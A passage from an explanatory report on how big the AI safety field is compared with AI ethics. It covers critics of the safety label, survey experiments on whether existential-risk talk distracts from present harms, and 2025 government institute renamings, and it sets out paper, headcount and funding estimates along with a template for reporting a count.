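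Fearnley and Habli see vagueness as a drawback of broadening the word "safety". They quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". But they also see a benefit. Engineers often have to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, and a broader meaning of "safety" puts more pressure on them to state which harms they have considered. Someone estimating the size of the field could likewise list the harms their count covers.

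### Ethics researchers who reject the label

Some of the strongest opposition to treating AI ethics and AI safety as one field comes from within AI ethics. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training their most advanced systems for at least six months. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount that some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers who were also trying to reduce AI's risks to society.

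Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied to the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, arguing that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. On this view, stories about a machine that escapes control draw attention away from the company that built and chose to sell it.

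In a paper summarized by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They argue that AGI's supporters use the language of safety while building systems that harm marginalized groups and concentrate power. In a blog post excerpted by OODA Loop, Emily Bender objects to calling the divide between the two sides a "schism" because the word implies a single community that later broke apart, and she says there never was one.

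None of these critics was discussing headcounts. But anyone who includes them in a total for "AI safety" counts them as part of a project they think does harm.

A defender of the joint count can reply that work can be classified without the worker's consent. If an audit finds a dangerous fault and the developer repairs it, the audit has reduced harm, whatever the auditor thinks of the term "AI safety". The origins of an idea also don't determine whether it is true. Even if Gebru and Torres are right about the history of AGI, an advanced system could still escape control.

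The reply is valid for a count of research topics but not for a count of supporters. If a campaigner says that 5,000 researchers are working to prevent an AI catastrophe, but 3,000 of them study bias and consider the catastrophe a fantasy, the campaigner has misrepresented most of them.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many ethics researchers object to the existential-risk framing because they think it distracts from harms that AI is already causing. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument in two steps. First, talk of existential risk has four effects:

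- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- technology executives come to dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
- companies steer the discussion toward future risks;
- politicians write laws for future systems instead of present ones.

Second, if it has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the first step. ChatGPT's success explains the rise in investment more simply than fear of extinction does, and executives were influential before anyone worried about AI. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, the opposite of what the argument would lead one to expect. They also reject the second step, since attention to one risk can increase attention to others, but they accept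 that there are some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to spend effort cleaning training data, while someone worried about loss of control may think this useless.

They give few examples, and one year in California can't represent every legislature. Co-author Risto Uuk also works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. But the critics have offered little systematic evidence of their own for the four effects.

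#### The survey experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk from AI changes what the public worries about. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

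Participants then rated several statements about AI. The table shows how headlines about existential risk changed their ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. A distraction effect would appear as a negative number.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
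| Impact if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six numbers is negative, a fall of 0.42. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so a few striking results could be expected by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall was just short of statistical significance, and it didn't reappear in the third and largest study. The only clearly significant change in the table is the rise of 0.18, which goes against the distraction argument.

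The third study doesn't rule out a very small distraction effect. Its published result for impact was a rise of 0.11 (p = 0.45), which implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4. The data are therefore consistent with a fall of 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but not with a fall as large as the one in the second study. The second study also included British participants and showed each person only one statement per type of risk, whereas the third included only Americans and showed each person all the statements.

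Participants rated each kind of risk separately, so they could rate both highly, whereas a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose between them. The experiments also measured opinions after a few headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people talk about AI, treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves the question open for funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The blog post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in citing the same study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

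#### A fixed pool of money and attention

Häggström thinks the conflict between the two fields rests mostly on misunderstandings. People on both sides imagine they are competing for a fixed amount of attention and resources. Häggström suggests that they would do better to join forces against the accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster.

The record of grants partly supports the view that AI ethics and AI safety don't compete for a fixed pool of money. Foundations made large new commitments to public-interest AI in 2023 and again through Humanity AI while grants for AI safety were also growing, which would be hard to explain if the pool were strictly fixed. But nobody knows what these foundations would have given if the public debate had been only about present harms. Some resources are also fixed, at least temporarily, such as a foundation's annual budget or the time available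 at a hearing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the divide between ethics and safety as a contest over scarce resources, including funding and public attention.

Two groups can cooperate without being counted together. For example, they can support the same transparency law and still report their numbers separately.

### How governments drew the line in 2025

The British and American governments took "safety" out of the names of their AI institutes in 2025. The UK's AI Safety Institute had started with a fairly broad remit. Fearnley and Habli quote an early description of its work that included biased outputs and systemic discrimination, as well as manipulation and effects on democracy. Nelson still thought the British approach was too narrow because it focused on technical problems with future advanced AI.

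In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would prioritize serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That scope doesn't exactly match a narrow count of AI safety. It includes fraud, which can ruin its victims but usually isn't a catastrophe for society. The institute has also kept working on alignment, which the word "security" doesn't obviously cover.

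The American institute's original mandate was broader still, ranging from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills, according to Albergotti. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A month later, the White House's AI Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's AI risk management framework.

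Toney and Probasco took the keywords for their search for research on trustworthy AI from that framework. The same search with keywords from a shorter framework might return fewer articles, even if the published research had not changed.

The former research director of the British institute thinks that opponents of AI safety associated it with "wokeness", and that this contributed to its rebranding as "AI security". If so, the committee attendee's worry in 2024 was justified, and Yudkowsky's advice to use separate names looks prudent. Ethics researchers could draw a different lesson, because once the British government had separated the two subjects, it kept the institute's work on weapons and cyberattacks and dropped the focus on bias.

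### Choosing a count for a purpose

Much of the dispute disappears when the person quoting a number says what it is for. The table gives four common purposes.

| Purpose | Suitable count | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that catastrophic risk is neglected | FTEs and money for AI safety in the narrow sense | Including compliance staff |
| Planning a workforce | People by skill and working time, across both fields | Sorting people by the cause they support |
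| Checking a company's conduct | Separate staff and budgets for each kind of harm | Accepting one responsible-AI total |
| Forecasting a market | Sales of clearly defined products | Treating sales as research funding |

To call a problem neglected is to make a claim about how much one more person or dollar would achieve. If 50 people in the world study how to control a deceptive AI agent, the 51st may well find something important that nobody has tried. That is true even if there are also 50,000 privacy officers, so a count that included them would make the problem look far less neglected than it is.

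Counting only people who say they want to prevent a catastrophe can also exaggerate how neglected AI safety is. An engineer who stops a bank's chatbot from obeying malicious instructions may be thinking only of the bank, but the same method could keep another model from helping someone build a weapon. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the same point with an example of two nearly identical experiments. The fairest evidence for neglect would therefore give one figure for people who aim to prevent catastrophe and another for people whose work would help prevent it even though they have other aims.

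A government that wants to test AI models before their release needs to know who could do the testing. Suppose a country has 400 people who test models for dangerous abilities, 300 who audit them for discrimination and 900 who handle legal compliance. A narrow count of the AI safety field would include only the first 400, and a broad one would include all 1,600. The number who could do the testing is probably close to 700, because the auditors already know how to design tests and interpret error rates, although some would need extra training. Most of the compliance lawyers could not do the job.

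Counting safety and ethics work in a single total makes it easy for a company to hide a cut to either. If a developer moves 40 people from research on loss of control to privacy reviews, its total responsible-AI headcount stays the same. A developer could also cut its work on bias while pointing to a growing safety team. Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn of a version of this called "safety-washing", in which a developer talks about distant catastrophes while resisting regulation that would work now.

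They also recommend that AI laboratories merge their ethics and safety teams, so that people who study toxic language and people who study deception learn from each other. This may well improve the research, but it could make such changes harder to detect. Albergotti reports that Google moved 90% of an ethics group, the Responsible Innovation Team, into its Trust and Safety team. Outsiders couldn't tell from the headcount whether the ethics work would continue. A company that merges its teams can still publish how much staff time goes to each kind of harm.

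For estimates of market size, a broad count of sales that includes ethics and responsible-AI products is suitable if the products are clearly defined. A vendor of tools for documenting models doesn't need to know whether its customers are worried about extinction or about fines. The count becomes misleading when someone quotes it as money spent on "AI safety", because readers may take it for research funding.

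### Who gains from a large or a small number

Safety advocates can use a small estimate to persuade donors that the field is neglected, or a large one to persuade politicians that concern about AI is mainstream. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that a broader framing could bring in more funding and support.

Counting ethics and responsible-AI work as AI safety could also help win public support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction haven't led to lasting public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when messages deal with nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. A campaigner who wants laws against catastrophic AI therefore has a reason to describe the field broadly in public, even while telling donors how small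 it is when defined narrowly.

Being counted in the AI safety total could give ethics researchers access to much larger grants, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini want safety funders to support research that doesn't mention catastrophe. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, sees this as opportunism and told Albergotti that confusion over the term "AI safety" benefits people preoccupied with diversity. But a joint total can also hurt ethics researchers by hiding cuts to their funding. If safety funding rose from $500 million to $1.5 billion while ethics funding fell from $110 million to $60 million, the total would still more than double.

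Companies usually benefit from a large estimate of the field's size because it makes them look responsible. Firms that sell responsible-AI software usually benefit too. Opponents of regulation can also use a large estimate to argue that thousands of people are already working on the problem.

An estimate can be correct even if someone has a motive for preferring it, but the motive is a reason to ask for separate counts, which are harder to misuse than a total. If an estimator reports 1,000 people in AI safety and 3,000 in AI ethics, with 500 people counted in both, a donor can see how small the safety field is, an ethics researcher can track whether ethics is shrinking, and anyone who wants a single total can work out that it is 3,500.

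## How much of the gap comes from adding ethics

Adding AI ethics to a count of AI safety papers usually doubles or triples it. But some published counts differ by a factor of about 200, mostly because the researchers searched different numbers of papers. In estimates of people and money, the largest differences come from using different units.

### Papers: share and corpus size

A paper count is the product of two numbers:

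papers counted = share of the corpus that qualifies × size of the corpus

ETO found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research, which implies a total of about 2.25 million AI articles (45,000 ÷ 0.02). In *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, the conference tracker has 215 safety papers among the 22,661 that three conferences accepted from 2019 to 2023, or 0.95%.

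The first total is 209 times the second because its corpus is 99 times as large and its share is 2.1 times as high (both factors are rounded).

If the shares were swapped, the larger corpus would still yield about 21,300 safety papers at the tracker's 0.95%, and the three conferences would yield only about 450 at 2%. The 2% is rounded, but if the true share were between 1.5% and 2.5%, the difference in share would still explain a factor of only 1.6 to 2.6.

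The periods in this comparison differ by a year. ETO's *AI safety*, the Almanac page with the newer data, implies about 56,300 articles for 2019–2024, and the tracker has 585 papers for the same six years. The last column of the table assumes that safety was still 2% of AI research.

| | ETO 2018–2023, tracker 2019–2023 | Both 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ETO's count | 45,000 | 56,300 |
| Tracker's count | 215 | 585 |
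| Total difference | 209-fold | 96-fold |
| Due to corpus size | 99-fold | 89-fold |
| Due to share | 2.1-fold | 1.1-fold |

The gap halves because safety papers became much more common at the conferences in 2024. In 2025 they made up 6.1% of papers there, three times their 2% share of the wider literature, even though the tracker's definition is narrower.

That reversal also exposes a weakness in the calculation, because three top conferences aren't a sample of all AI research. The difference in share therefore reflects both the definitions and what people in each corpus study. If the tracker's classifier were applied to all 2.25 million articles, it might label far fewer than 0.95% as safety research, and the definition would then explain more of the gap. Toner and Acharya's older search of the wider literature, which left out fairness, gave about 0.8%. By that figure, the definition would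 account for a factor of about 2.5, but this is a rough estimate because their list of topics was narrower.

The difference in share isn't all due to ethics either, because ETO's total also includes robustness and explainability work that the tracker mostly puts in another class. Silva shows how much this can matter by comparing 4,317 papers that Roytburg and Miller had also classified. Of the 1,882 papers Roytburg and Miller's language model labeled as safety, Silva's first reading classified only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability and explainability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics.

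Adding just the reliability papers to that 27% would multiply it by 2.1, the same factor by which ETO's share and the tracker's differ for the earlier period. The match is a coincidence, but it means technical work alone could explain the difference. ETO's total has no separate figure for fairness, so nobody can say how much of the difference comes from including ethics.

### Adding ethics within one corpus

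Counting both fields in the same corpus removes the effect of corpus size. Three collections allow this:

- Roytburg and Miller have 3,483 papers with safety keywords. Adding the papers that have only ethics keywords brings the total to 6,442, or 1.8 times as many.
- Stanford HAI has 641 papers on security and safety in 2025 and 1,521 on responsible AI as a whole, or 2.4 times as many.
- Silva has 2,182 safety papers and 6,408 on safety and ethics together, or 2.9 times as many.

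Silva's factor is the highest mainly because its safety class is the narrowest. The factor also changes a lot over time. The middle row of the table is calculated by subtraction.

| Years | Safety papers | Ethics papers | Total | Total ÷ safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 318 | 352 | 10.4 |
| 2021–2024 | 866 | 2,695 | 3,561 | 4.1 |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 1,213 | 2,495 | 1.9 |
| All six years | 2,182 | 4,226 | 6,408 | 2.9 |

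In 2020, adding ethics made the total ten times as large. By 2025 safety had overtaken ethics, so adding ethics slightly less than doubled the count. Someone whose picture of the field dates from 2020 will greatly overestimate the share of ethics in a broad count today.

The size of the gap also depends on which ethics topics are counted. Silva's ethics class contains 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination and 976 on privacy and surveillance. Adding only the fairness papers to the 2,182 on safety gives 3,960, or 1.8 times the narrow total. Adding privacy as well gives 4,936, or 2.3 times. The other 1,472 ethics papers, on subjects such as misinformation, copyright, auditing and law, account for the rest of the gap.

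Differences in definition can produce a hundredfold gap within one corpus, but only if the narrower definition is extremely narrow. In Silva's collection, 28 safety papers are mainly about AI control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk. The total for safety and ethics is 229 times that. Counting all 2,182 safety papers instead of those 28 multiplies the count by 78, and adding ethics multiplies it by a further 2.9.

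Few people would defend 28 as the size of the field's research output, because interpretability and alignment training, which Silva counts separately, are also meant to help people keep control of advanced systems. But people who think of AI safety as work on deceptive models and biological weapons may be surprised that such work makes up so little of even a narrow count.

### People: the gap before any ethics researchers

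The 2025 estimate puts the AI safety field at 1,109 FTEs. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors who wrote only on safety, 8.7 times as many. Adding those who wrote on ethics or on both multiplies the count by another 2.1, to 20,690, which is about 19 times the 2025 estimate.

Most of the first jump, from FTEs to safety authors, comes from people who have only one paper. Only 1,233 safety authors had two or more papers in six years, which is 1.1 times the FTE estimate. The two counts still cover many different people, because nearly half of the FTEs are in policy, governance and advocacy, where few people publish at machine-learning conferences. There are 15.5 times as many safety authors as technical FTEs (620), or twice as many if we count only authors with at least two papers.

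The headcount and the FTE estimate could both be right. If the 9,634 authors spent an average of 11.5% of their working time on safety, their work would add up to 1,109 FTEs. An author who worked full time for four months on one safety paper, and did no other safety work in the six years, would average less than 6%.

The technical definition also affects the size of the gap. If authors divide in the same way as the papers that Silva compared, only about 27% of the 9,634, or 2,600, worked on safety in the narrow sense. This adjustment is crude because papers have different numbers of authors, but it would reduce the gap from 8.7-fold to about 2.4-fold without reclassifying any ethics researchers.

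Corporate staff could create another large gap. The broad total would need about 10,000 more FTEs to be ten times the narrow one, which is equivalent to 33 to 45 programs the size of Microsoft's (220 to 300 FTEs). Few companies have that many people doing this work, but thousands of smaller programs could easily add up to 10,000 FTEs. Most of those people would do legal, privacy and security work rather than research on AI ethics.

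### Money: where a tenfold gap appears

The comparison has to start with grants alone. AI safety funders expect to commit up to $1.85 billion in 2026, and the main ethics programs add about $110 million. The table then adds the other kinds of funding.

| What the total includes | Total for 2026 | Multiple of safety grants |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety grants | $1.85 billion | 1.0 |
| Safety and ethics grants | $1.96 billion | 1.1 |
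| All grants, plus the highest estimate of vendor revenue | $4.68 billion | 2.5 |
| All grants, plus large companies' own programs | $9.06 billion | 4.9 |

The last two rows are alternatives, because company budgets already include payments to vendors. The last row uses the rough $7.1 billion estimate for the largest companies outside China.

None of these totals is ten times the safety grants, but two reasonable changes would produce a ratio that high. One is to use the $503 million that safety funders committed in 2025. If the amounts for ethics grants and company programs stay the same, the broad total becomes $7.7 billion, about 15 times the narrow one. This calculation mixes figures from two years, and it shows how much the ratio changes when grants more than triple.

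The other change is to include smaller companies. Stanford HAI's survey also covers companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion. Taking the lowest amount in each spending range, as in the estimate for the largest companies, gives an average of about $5.8 million:

0.37 × $1 million + 0.20 × $5 million + 0.12 × $10 million + 0.05 × $25 million + 0.04 × $50 million ≈ $5.8 million

The other 22% expected to spend less than $1 million, so they count as zero. About 1,600 companies spending that average would raise the 2026 total to ten times the safety grants. There are thousands of companies in this range, though many probably spend less than those that answered the survey. A tenfold gap is therefore plausible if the total includes company budgets, but a hundredfold gap would require about 30,000 companies spending that average.

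Comparing one year's grants with a market forecast for another year is the easiest way to get a hundredfold gap. Cervicorn forecasts a market of $68.93 billion in 2035, which is 137 times the safety grants of 2025. Its estimate of the 2025 market, $1.42 billion, is less than three times those grants.

Including ethics accounts for little of the jump to company budgets, since far more organizations in the survey were working on inaccuracy and cybersecurity than on fairness. Removing every fairness project from these budgets would probably still leave several billion dollars, most of it for work that has nothing to do with preventing catastrophe.

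### A form for reporting a count

Anyone estimating the field's size can prevent most of this confusion by reporting the unit, the period, the corpus, the topics included, how overlap was handled, and the narrow and broad totals side by side. The table gives these details for Silva's collection.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | Papers that a conference accepted for its main program |
| Period | 2020–2025, all six years added together |
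| Corpus | 69,290 papers with usable abstracts from ten conferences; no workshops, journals, preprints or company reports |
| Topics in the narrow total | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe |
| Topics added for the broad total | Discrimination, privacy, accountability and other harms to people and groups |
| Topics in neither total | Robustness and explanation of narrow or deployed models, unless the paper is mainly about ethics |
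| Treatment of overlap | One class per paper, so no paper counts twice; the number of papers that belong to both fields is unknown |
| Narrow total | 2,182 papers, or 3.1% of the corpus |
| Broad total | 6,408 papers, or 9.2% of the corpus |
| Broad ÷ narrow | 2.9 |

The row for topics in neither total, such as robustness, can matter as much as ethics does. Both totals are too low for a reader who considers robustness part of AI safety.

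For a headcount, the corpus would be the list of organizations, and the unit would determine whether two half-time employees count as one or two. For money, the unit would be commitments, payments, revenue or budgets, and the treatment of overlap would cover money that one funder passes to another. A three-year grant should appear with both its full amount and its amount per year.

Some published counts lack the information needed to complete the form. For ETO's 45,000 articles, the unit, period, corpus and topics are available, but the narrow total has to stay blank until someone separates the fairness articles and the other technical work from the rest.
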